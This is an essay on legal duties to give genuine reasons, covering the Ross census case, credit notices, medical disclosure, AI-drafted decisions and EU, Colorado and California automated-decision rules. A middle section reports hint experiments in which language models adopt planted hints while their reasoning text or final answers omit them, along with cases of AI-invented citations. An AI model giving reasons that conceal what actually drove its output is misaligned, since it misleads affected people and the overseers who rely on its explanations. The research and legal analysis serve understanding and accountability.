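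The challengers succeeded in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Doubts about this account began when the government added a second memorandum from Ross to the court file. In it, he disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017, and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The challengers then obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal documents and questioned some officials, though not Ross.

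The documents showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and they contained no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office to request it, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Their letter drew heavily on material from Ross's staff. The Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

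The Court held 5–4 that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the duty to explain is meant to produce genuine justifications, and that accepting invented ones would defeat its purpose. But a different majority, also including Roberts, found the decision reasonable and supported by the evidence, so the explanation would have been adequate if it had been true.

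Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate explanation. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross also had other reasons. Several Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the request, including the head of its voting section. Ross had also changed his plan in response to the Census Bureau's advice, by combining the question with existing government records. Thomas thought a suspicious judge could make almost any set of facts look like a conspiracy. He predicted that opponents of every major policy would now allege pretext, citing a 2015 order on internet regulation that critics blamed on pressure from President Obama.

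Justice Alito would have barred judges from reviewing the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. He warned that any of about 1,000 trial judges could now order cabinet members to be questioned.

Thomas has a point that the evidence doesn't prove Ross was indifferent to voting rights by March 2018, since someone who goes looking for a reason may come to believe it. But Ross had presented himself as responding to a routine request, when his department had gone to great lengths to obtain that request. This was misleading whatever he had come to believe. The fear of constant questioning is also overstated, because the Court agreed that the trial judge had ordered questioning too soon, and few challengers will have 12,000 pages of internal documents.

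The ruling did not forbid the question. But SCOTUSblog reported on 27 June, the day of the decision, that the government had told the justices it had to finalise the census form by the end of the month. The 2020 census did not include the question.

### Lenders and doctors

A lender gets no such benefit of the doubt, because a credit notice must describe the factors that the lender actually considered. A lender breaks this rule if it states a reason that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it, and the applicant does not have to show bad faith. A late correction does not fix an inadequate notice. GMAC gave Mr Fischl a fuller explanation by telephone, but this did not make up for its letter.

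The stricter rule makes sense because applicants act on the reasons they are given. It is also easier to apply, because a scorecard records how many points each factor contributed, while no such record exists of Ross's thoughts. But when an employee refuses a loan on judgment alone, the lender's real reason can be as hard to prove as a minister's.

Medical law avoids much of this difficulty by requiring doctors to disclose what *might* have influenced them. The main case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). In October 1976 Dr David Golde told John Moore, who had leukaemia, that he needed his spleen removed to slow the disease. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research, and knew cells like Moore's could be valuable. Until 1983 Moore kept travelling from Seattle to Los Angeles to give samples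 of blood, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde had told him the visits were necessary for his health. Meanwhile, Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells and acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that wanted to exploit it. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was told they had none.

The case had not yet gone to trial, so the judges assumed that Moore's account was true. They rejected his claim that Golde had taken his property, but held that a doctor must disclose any personal interest, in research or money, that may affect the doctor's medical judgment. Moore did not have to prove that the operation was unnecessary, because a reasonable patient would want to know that the doctor recommending it had another motive, even if it was good treatment.

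Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not harm a patient's health. The judges accepted this for a doctor who thinks of the research only after the operation. But they said that a doctor who already has the research in mind may take it into account, "consciously or unconsciously", when recommending the operation. They also acknowledged that disclosure might distract patients from their health, but left patients to decide what matters to them.

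Golde's interest is enough if it could have affected his advice, so nobody has to find out what he was really thinking in October 1976. Such an interest is much easier to prove than a motive, and the rule covers doctors who sincerely believe that money has not influenced them.

### A good justification that influenced nobody

It remains unclear what a sound reason is worth if it played no part in the decision.

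One view is that a sound reason justifies a decision equally well whether or not it was the real one. A mathematical proof is just as valid if its author only wanted a prize. Likewise, if a citizenship question on the census is a reasonable way to collect useful data, it remains reasonable even if Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted it for something else. Judges routinely uphold statutes and other judges' rulings on this basis. This approach also suits decisions by committees, which may have no single real reason.

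The other answer is that such a reason is worth very little, because people who have already made up their minds can usually find an argument. Ross's policy director tried two other agencies before he found one that would make the request. He would probably have kept looking if the voting rights argument had also failed, so finding a respectable argument is weak evidence that the decision was good. Disproving the argument would not have changed Ross's mind, and the argument would also be a poor guide to what he would do next.

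The first answer is better for someone deciding whether a policy should exist. An agency can use a newly found justification by making a new decision that relies on it, as Nielsen could have done. The second is better for someone who has to act on the reason. If a lender refuses Ms Reyes because of her heavy borrowing but writes "income" in the notice, she could spend a year getting a better-paid job and be refused again, even though her income may well have been low enough to justify the first refusal.

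## Reasons written by language models

A language model can generate a fluent statement of reasons in seconds. Sometimes it explains its own output, as when an official asks it whether to pay a claim and gets a recommendation with reasoning. In other cases a person or a separate scoring model has already decided, and the language model only drafts the letter explaining the decision. Researchers have run many experiments on models' explanations of their own answers, but most of the evidence on drafting comes from a handful of recent court cases.

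### Why a model writes before it answers

A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. Suppose a model has to calculate a claimant's average weekly earnings from thirteen irregular payslips. If it writes down a running total, it can use that total in later steps. Without written steps, it would have to calculate the average in one go and would make more mistakes.

Reasoning text is therefore more like rough working than a letter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites an argument that such text is best seen as an "externalized computational state", not as something meant to inform a reader. Rough working can help produce an answer but omit things that affected it and include steps that made no difference. The same paper cites research by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often continue to generate reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

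*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. Information can pass through the reasoning text, or it can affect the answer directly without appearing there. The payslip total probably takes the first route, because the model needs the figure. But if the file also contains a neighbour's letter calling the claimant a liar, the letter could make a refusal more likely without being mentioned in the text. One check is to alter the reasoning text, for example by changing the payslip total, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that total.

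Many people never see the model's reasoning text. Some companies show users only a summary, and an official writing a letter might copy only the model's final answer. Either the summary or the letter can omit a factor that appears in the full text.

### The hint experiment

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's answer, so researchers plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models questions containing hints towards one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The hints swayed the answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention them. Those models predate current ones, which developers train to reason at length.

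The usual version of the experiment now has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = cases with a switch and an acknowledgement ÷ all cases with a switch

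In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Written hints switched the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge hints. The models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

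The results also depended heavily on the hint and on how the text was judged. Young's second method was to search each text for keywords, then ask a panel of three other models about any text that had none.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
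| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. The keyword search counted any text that mentioned an expert's opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on that opinion. Many texts probably mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of independent work, much as a benefits official might note a neighbour's tip in the file and then write as if only the electricity bill mattered.

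DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible change in the model, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also reports that results vary with how a cue reaches the model. A council choosing a model should therefore not treat one published rate as a measure of how far it can trust the model's reasoning.

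In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the final answers may omit it simply because they are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Either way, a person who received only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

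Even if a model acknowledges most improper influences, the reader of a single text is left in some doubt. Suppose neighbours' tips improperly sway 100 of every 1,000 recommendations that a model makes, and its reasoning text mentions the tip in 70 of those 100 and in none of the other 900. Of the 930 texts that do not mention a tip, 30, or about 3%, omit one that changed the recommendation. If the model acknowledged only 25 of the 100 influences, the figure would be 75 out of 975, or nearly 8%. A text that does not mention a tip is somewhat reassuring, because the risk was 10% before reading it, but the reader cannot tell the 30 misleading texts from the other 900 by their content.

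### Whether hints are a fair test

Real files rarely contain a stolen answer key, so models might treat ordinary evidence differently from the hints in these experiments. They could acknowledge it more often or less often. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, experiments with wrong hints overstate how often models acknowledge the useful information in an ordinary file.

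A model may also switch answers by chance, in which case it is right not to mention the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the experiment, with only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. This makes the model unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

The most important reply is a 2025 finding by two groups of researchers, reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can adopt a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down. If the hint were a coded message that took ten steps to decode, the model would probably have to write out those steps, where a reader would see them.

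This is a good reason to trust a written calculation from thirteen payslips. It helps less with the finding that ended Ms Hale's benefit, because a model can infer that two people are a couple from a man's name on an electricity bill without writing out any steps. Many disputed official decisions depend on similar judgments, such as whether a witness is credible or a hardship is serious enough. When a model makes these judgments, it could easily be influenced by something it never mentions.

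Some researchers also argue that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and the law does not require an exhaustive explanation either. But the experiment keeps only cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Unless the change was a coincidence, the hint caused it, so omitting the hint is more like a lender leaving out a principal reason than an inspector leaving out a minor point.

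A council could run the experiment on its own system by adding a neighbour's tip to copies of a few hundred old files, comparing the model's recommendations with and without it, and reading the reasoning wherever the recommendation changed. The council would learn more from this than from a rate based on exam questions.

### Drafting reasons for an official to sign

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The model reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supplies an analysis. A human referee then reviews the recommendation. The department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

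A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Signing is therefore always easier, and a busy referee may start to look for reasons to agree. The person who appealed may also have trouble getting a mistake corrected later, because a Nevada court reviewing the decision cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

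Pasquale rejects the comparison between a language model and a law clerk who drafts opinions for a judge, partly because a clerk has experience of the world and a model only predicts text. This seems the weaker of his two arguments. A referee who signs a clerk's draft without reading it has failed just as badly as one who does the same with a model's draft, so the problem cannot lie entirely in who or what wrote it.

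Pasquale's other argument is about what the law requires of the person who decides. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a statute required a minister to consider what people had written about a sacred site before deciding whether to protect it. The minister relied on a summary. The judges held that staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he had to know this himself and form his own view. Justice Kiefel wrote that otherwise he would be considering "someone else's view of them". Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission, but thinks the minister must deal personally with the core arguments. A referee probably could not do that in five minutes if the hearing was at all complicated.

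A summary can mislead even an official who writes every word of the decision. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, describes two generative AI tools that the UK Home Office uses in every asylum decision, one of which summarises the case. The group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants about the tools, and that its experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. If a summary leaves out an injury that supports a claim of torture, the official may refuse the claim with sincere and well-written reasons that do not address the case the claimant made.

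Sometimes the decision comes from another system, and even the official does not know the reasons. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though it can make that duty harder to meet. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud in claims for childcare benefits. For most of the 2010s, the authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality, and the civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why a family had scored highly.

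Those civil servants could at least see that they had no explanation. With a family's file and a high score as input, a language model could easily have generated a paragraph about irregular payments and missing receipts, even if the score came from the parents' nationality. They would then have had a false explanation and less reason to ask questions. To explain the score, someone has to test the scoring system itself, for example with an attribution method.

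### What courts have held so far

The fullest ruling on AI-drafted reasons is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). An arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim for millions of dollars from a public health institution. None of the legal articles and judgments cited in his reasons existed. The court annulled the award in April 2026.

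According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the judge accepted that AI may help with research, structure and drafting. But a decision-maker may not hand over the legal analysis or adopt AI-generated text without careful review. The parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his own decision and reasons. A decision might survive if AI played only a small part, or if the errors were peripheral.

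Courts normally protect the secrecy of a decision-maker's deliberations, but Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* also reads the ruling to mean that invented citations or other signs of AI use may justify an exception. A court could then make the decision-maker explain how they used the model and disclose the prompts. The blog's author is otherwise optimistic about AI in public administration, and has suggested that it could help officials write better reasons than they would alone.

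Later cases involved similar errors, but each is a weaker precedent than it looks:

- In October 2026 a South African judge stopped an arbitration that a labour commissioner had allowed, according to Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*. The commissioner had cited a judgment that did not exist, and the judge inferred that he had used AI. Arbitrators who use it for research must check that each judgment exists and then read it. But the commissioner's ruling was also a "nullity" for a separate reason, because the employer was in a form of insolvency protection that barred such claims.
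- The parole board in Tasmania had banned Sue Neill-Fraser, who was convicted of murder and maintains her innocence, from claiming in the media that she was wrongly convicted. A document supporting the ban cited fictitious cases, as The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports. In September 2026 a judge declared the ban invalid, on grounds that included unfair procedure and uncertainty. According to the blog post SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), the state had conceded these points, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute about AI.
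- A Canadian tribunal took away a man's refugee status and quoted a Federal Court ruling that nobody could find. In November 2026 a judge sent the case back, because the invented quotation appeared to settle the main question, which was whether harassment is a serious crime. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that nobody raised the use of AI in court. The man's own lawyer blamed carelessness, and the tribunal's members have instructions not to use AI.

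The Canadian judge did not need to know who or what had written the quotation. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase without a citation. Setting authorship aside seems right, because an invented authority is useless to the reader whoever made it up. It also means a false citation is poor evidence of AI use.

Some judges have voluntarily disclosed their use of AI. Judge McNall used it to summarise documents in a 2025 British tax case, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. He explained that he was making a limited procedural decision from written submissions, without a hearing or any need to judge anyone's honesty. Nevada's appeals have none of these features. Quebec's courts have been more cautious since the arbitration case. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud,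 2026) reports that they issued guidelines in September 2026 restricting how judges may use generative AI.

The Quebec, South African, Tasmanian and Canadian cases all involved invented authorities. This fault is easy to prove, since a lawyer only has to look for the case, and software can check citations before a letter goes out. It is harder to say what a court should do with an AI-drafted letter that contains no mistakes.

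### Two identical letters

The specific letter refusing Ms Demir's food van a late licence cited queues beneath bedroom windows and sound readings showing that the street is quiet by midnight. An official could write that letter after reading the file and weighing the readings against her arguments. An official in another town could refuse an identical application after glancing at the first page, because he dislikes food vans, then give a model the file and the word "refuse" and get exactly the same letter.

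A reader can check much of either letter. Ms Demir can ask for the sound readings, see whether they support the claim about midnight, and notice if the letter ignores one of her arguments. But the letters have the same words, so every such check will give the same result for both. Software that claims to detect AI-generated text can't tell them apart either.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a similar comparison with models in both roles. The researchers asked models to solve problems step by step, and separately gave them the correct answers and asked for convincing reasoning to support them. They looked for differences in the models' internal activity between the two tasks. Someone who receives a letter giving reasons for a decision has no comparable evidence to examine.

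The rule against after-the-fact reasons would not apply to the generated letter, because the letter arrives with the decision. British courts would probably accept it unless someone proved bad faith. It would be unlawful under the Australian rule for medical panels, which requires reasons to set out the actual path of reasoning, but the applicant would have no way to discover the breach.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that this should not trouble anyone, because only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. Human motives are hidden too, and may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision in law. The article adds that if motives count at all, the institution's motives matter, not those of the person who signed. Courtney Cox makes the related point that human judges also struggle to explain their decisions, especially when they are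 unsure what they ought to do (Frazier and Cox 2026, *Scaling Laws*).

This argument has some merit. If the council treats the generated letter as a commitment, Ms Demir can rely on it when she applies to trade until 11 pm. But she will be at a disadvantage if the same official handles her new application, because he still dislikes food vans.

Another problem with the argument is that a good letter for a bad decision used to be hard to write. An official who cannot find a respectable ground for a refusal may think again, as a judge may when a judgment "will not write". A model removes much of that difficulty. The second official could instead have typed "approve" and received a sensible letter about the silent battery and the small number of customers. If the model can write a convincing letter for either result, the quality of the letter is weak evidence that anyone considered the application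 properly.

Records kept at the time could distinguish the two cases:

| Record | The official who weighed the evidence | The official who glanced at the file |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Opened the sound readings before refusing | Never opened them |
| Notes | Mention the queues before the refusal | Contain no reasons until the model supplies them |
| Prompt | None | Contains the result but no reasons |

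The prompt is probably the most useful of these. An official who types "refuse because of the queues, and cite the sound readings" has only had help with the writing, while one who types just "refuse" has asked the model for the reasons as well. The time of each entry also matters. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada now sends officers' decision notes with its refusal letters (*Explaining application refusals*, 2025). This helps an applicant whose officer wrote the notes while deciding, but a model can generate notes as easily as a letter.

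None of these records would show what the official was thinking. An official who dislikes food vans can open every document, write careful notes about queues and still refuse because of that dislike. If a model had made the recommendation, the council could at least run the model again without the sound readings and see whether the result changed.

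## What laws on automated decisions require an explanation to contain

Most duties to give reasons are older than the software that now makes or influences many decisions, but legislators in Europe and the United States have been adding duties specifically for automated decisions. The new laws differ most on whether people have to ask for an explanation and whether it must include the reasons for the decision in their own case.

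Suppose Mr Lind applies to rent a flat from a large property company. Its software puts his risk of missing rent at 82 out of 100, and the company automatically refuses anyone above 70. The software used his income, his three addresses in the past five years and two late payments that his last landlord reported. The late payments were another tenant's, and without them he would have scored 55. What the company must tell him depends on where the flat is.

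### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the European Court of Justice adopted a reading close to the second.

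An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, referred to in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances too weak. CK asked the agency how it had reached this result. An Austrian court held that the agency had not explained enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought it had. CK challenged the authority, and the court hearing the challenge noticed that the information the agency had disclosed suggested good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

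The European Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation. The explanation must also let people understand which of their data the system used and how. The judges reasoned that people need to understand an automated decision to effectively use their GDPR right to contest it.

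The word "actually" rules out a plausible account that played no part in the result, as Regulation B does for lenders.

The judges also suggested that a company might meet the standard with a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed their result. If the company told Mr Lind that he would have scored 55 without the late payments, he would know what to dispute. But the judges did not say which changes a company should describe. The company might instead tell him that a much higher income would have got him the flat, which could be true but would not help him find the mistake.

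Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that national law may not settle the question in advance, as an Austrian law did by generally denying people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. This arrangement is sensible because a company is a poor judge of its own need for secrecy, but few people who are refused a flat will wait for a court to decide.

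The right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the same court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it. Credit agencies therefore can't avoid the duty by pointing out that the bank or phone company made the final decision. Mr Lind's refusal clearly counts. Ms Hale's housing benefit case is more doubtful, since the score led the official to examine her file more closely but did not determine the official's conclusion.

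### Two newer European rights

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a *high-risk* AI system, whether they are made by people or fully automated. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit assessment and public benefits. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision".

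The Act doesn't define "main elements". They could be the grounds of the decision, the factors behind the score, or both. But the phrase refers to the decision and not just the output, so an official who adds considerations of their own should have to include them in the explanation. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention tenant screening. Mr Lind's score probably falls under the entry for creditworthiness, because it predicts whether he will pay. The Act's preamble also mentions housing as something that credit scores affect. A score predicting noise or damage would be harder to fit into the list.

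The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in this list. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it would have little to apply to until those rules take effect.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires EU countries to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. A lender that refuses an application must promptly tell the applicant and disclose any automated processing of data in the assessment. The applicant can then ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review.

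An American borrower has a firmer right to the specific reasons, but the federal credit notice rules give no right to have a person reconsider the decision. The directive does not apply to Mr Lind because renting a flat is not borrowing.

### What Colorado's statute requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health providers. For the law to apply, the software must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

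If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has thirty days to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it;
- a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and to seek human review, and how to use them.

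The statute does not expressly require the company to give its reasons. The company could tell Mr Lind that it refused him because software gave his application too high a score. That accurately describes the software's role, but it would not be an acceptable reason from a lender under Regulation B.

This omission is odd, because the statute's definition of human review requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's answer. A company that offers a proper review therefore needs to know the main factors already, and putting them in the notice would take little extra work.

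Mr Lind can have the late payments corrected, but the right to correction does not cover scores, predictions or opinions. To get a new decision, he would have to ask for a review, which the company has to offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The statute does not cover tools used solely to summarise or draft material for human review, and it excludes the communication of decisions. A language model that only drafts the refusal letter therefore seems to be outside it. The statute also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, which might include a system like the one that scored Ms Hale's claim.

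Under Colorado's statute, a company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has withheld something. The European Court of Justice requires companies to show the disputed information to a judge or regulator first, but Colorado does not. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, so Mr Lind could not use it to bring a suit like Mr Fischl's against GMAC over a vague letter. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies sixty days to fix a violation.

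### From the first draft to the adopted rules

The legislature left the details to the attorney general. In August 2026 the first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* went well beyond the statute's list. A company would have had to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason rested on an inference or a score, the notice would have had to disclose that inference or score and identify the data behind it. A company unable to explain the principal reasons accurately would have been in breach, even if its model was too complex to explain.

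The draft's examples were less demanding than its text. In one, a landlord charges a tenant a higher deposit because the tenant's risk score for property damage is 82 out of 100. The notice has to give the score and say that it was based on "prior rental history and credit score". A tenant reading this would not know whether the history contained damage, late rent or nothing. The Colorado Department of Law also considered "health condition information" specific enough, though an applicant with asthma and a bad back would not know which condition had counted.

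The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Under this draft, people could obtain their final score, ranking or prediction by requesting their data. Companies would have to identify the sources of personal data by name, including data brokers, employers and courts. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

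The October draft also included a presumption that software had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw objected that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool, and the company would then have to prove that the reviewer reached the conclusion independently. This is a real burden, but someone has to bear it, and only the company has the records.

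The Chamber also argued that disclosing scores would help competitors and fraudsters work out how a model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little, though thousands of scores matched with their inputs might reveal a lot. The Chamber wanted companies to name only categories of sources, such as "public records", arguing that the statute would not mention categories if it required names. This reading is strained, because the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" of data separately. Crenshaw's objection to the deadline is more persuasive, since companies would have fifteen days to list every third party holding relevant data that they did not hold themselves.

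Other business groups focused on scope and timing. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted a higher threshold for material influence, closer to California's. At the public hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other industry groups complained of possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

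Consumer groups thought the drafts were too weak. A lawyer for EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the hearing that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". In earlier comments, EPIC and two other groups had asked for a broader definition of the decisions covered, more specific guidance on disclosing data, and risk assessments before companies use a system.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers considered. Such records would be particularly useful because they would help tell a real review from a quick approval.

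The department had adopted final rules by 2 December. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and state when a company can decline a request for human review. The August draft's requirement to give principal reasons and the October draft's provisions on scores and sources bind companies only where the adopted text repeats them, but the statute's own list applies regardless.

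Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law in April 2026, and the attorney general agreed that month not to enforce it for the time being. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. It isn't clear how much of the case can survive now that the legislature has replaced the earlier law with the new statute.

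### Lenders that already send federal notices

Colorado's statute lets a lender use its federal credit notice instead of sending a second one, but only if the federal notice contains everything Colorado requires. The lender can add a short statement that software materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and exercising rights under Colorado law. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, pointed out that even attaching a separate Colorado disclosure to the federal notice would still require lenders to draft it, change computer systems and train staff. It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement.

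The August draft would have required less of lenders. A federal notice would have been enough if the lender sent it within thirty days and added the instructions and the explanation of rights. The lender would not have had to describe the software's role or give principal reasons under the Colorado rules.

This exemption would have done little harm in lending, because Regulation B already requires lenders to give principal reasons. But the Colorado Department of Law also offered it to anyone sending a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies when a landlord or employer acts on a consumer report. That Act does not require a landlord to say why it refused a tenant. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software and consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The other 77 would have received federal notices and a description of their rights, but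 not the principal reasons.

The same would have happened to Mr Lind if the company had bought his score from a screening agency in a consumer report. He would have been owed the reasons only because the company calculated the score itself. That difference seems unjustified, since a bought score is at least as likely to be based on somebody else's late payments.

### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions also require compliance from 1 January 2027. They cover fewer companies and fewer systems than Colorado's, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Colorado sets no minimum business size, while California covers a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

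The software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. It doesn't meet this test if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If an employee reviewed Mr Lind's score in this way and agreed with it, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's probably still would. Companies therefore have a reason to introduce proper human review, but also a reason to claim they have done so when an employee only glances at the score.

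California requires more explanation when its rules apply. Before using the software, the business must tell people what kinds of personal information affect the output, how it will use the output and what part a person will play. After the decision, people can ask what the system's purpose was, how it processed their information, what the output was and how the business used it. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the explanation of the processing includes the parameters that generated the output.

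Businesses must also generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Mr Lind would have to ask to see his 82, but the company could not answer him with a general description of its software.

### Algorithms in public agencies

The general rules on reasons already require public agencies to state lawful grounds, and some European countries have added duties for agencies that use algorithms. In France, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the agency must explain how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to that person's case, with their weights where appropriate.

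This is more detailed than anything in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It suits a points system, such as one that ranks families for nursery places, better than a machine-learning model whose inputs interact.

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that an agency may not rely on an algorithm alone to make a decision unless it can explain to the person affected, in detail and in intelligible form, how the algorithm worked in their case. The ruling therefore bars agencies from relying solely on systems that revise their own rules without the agency's control.

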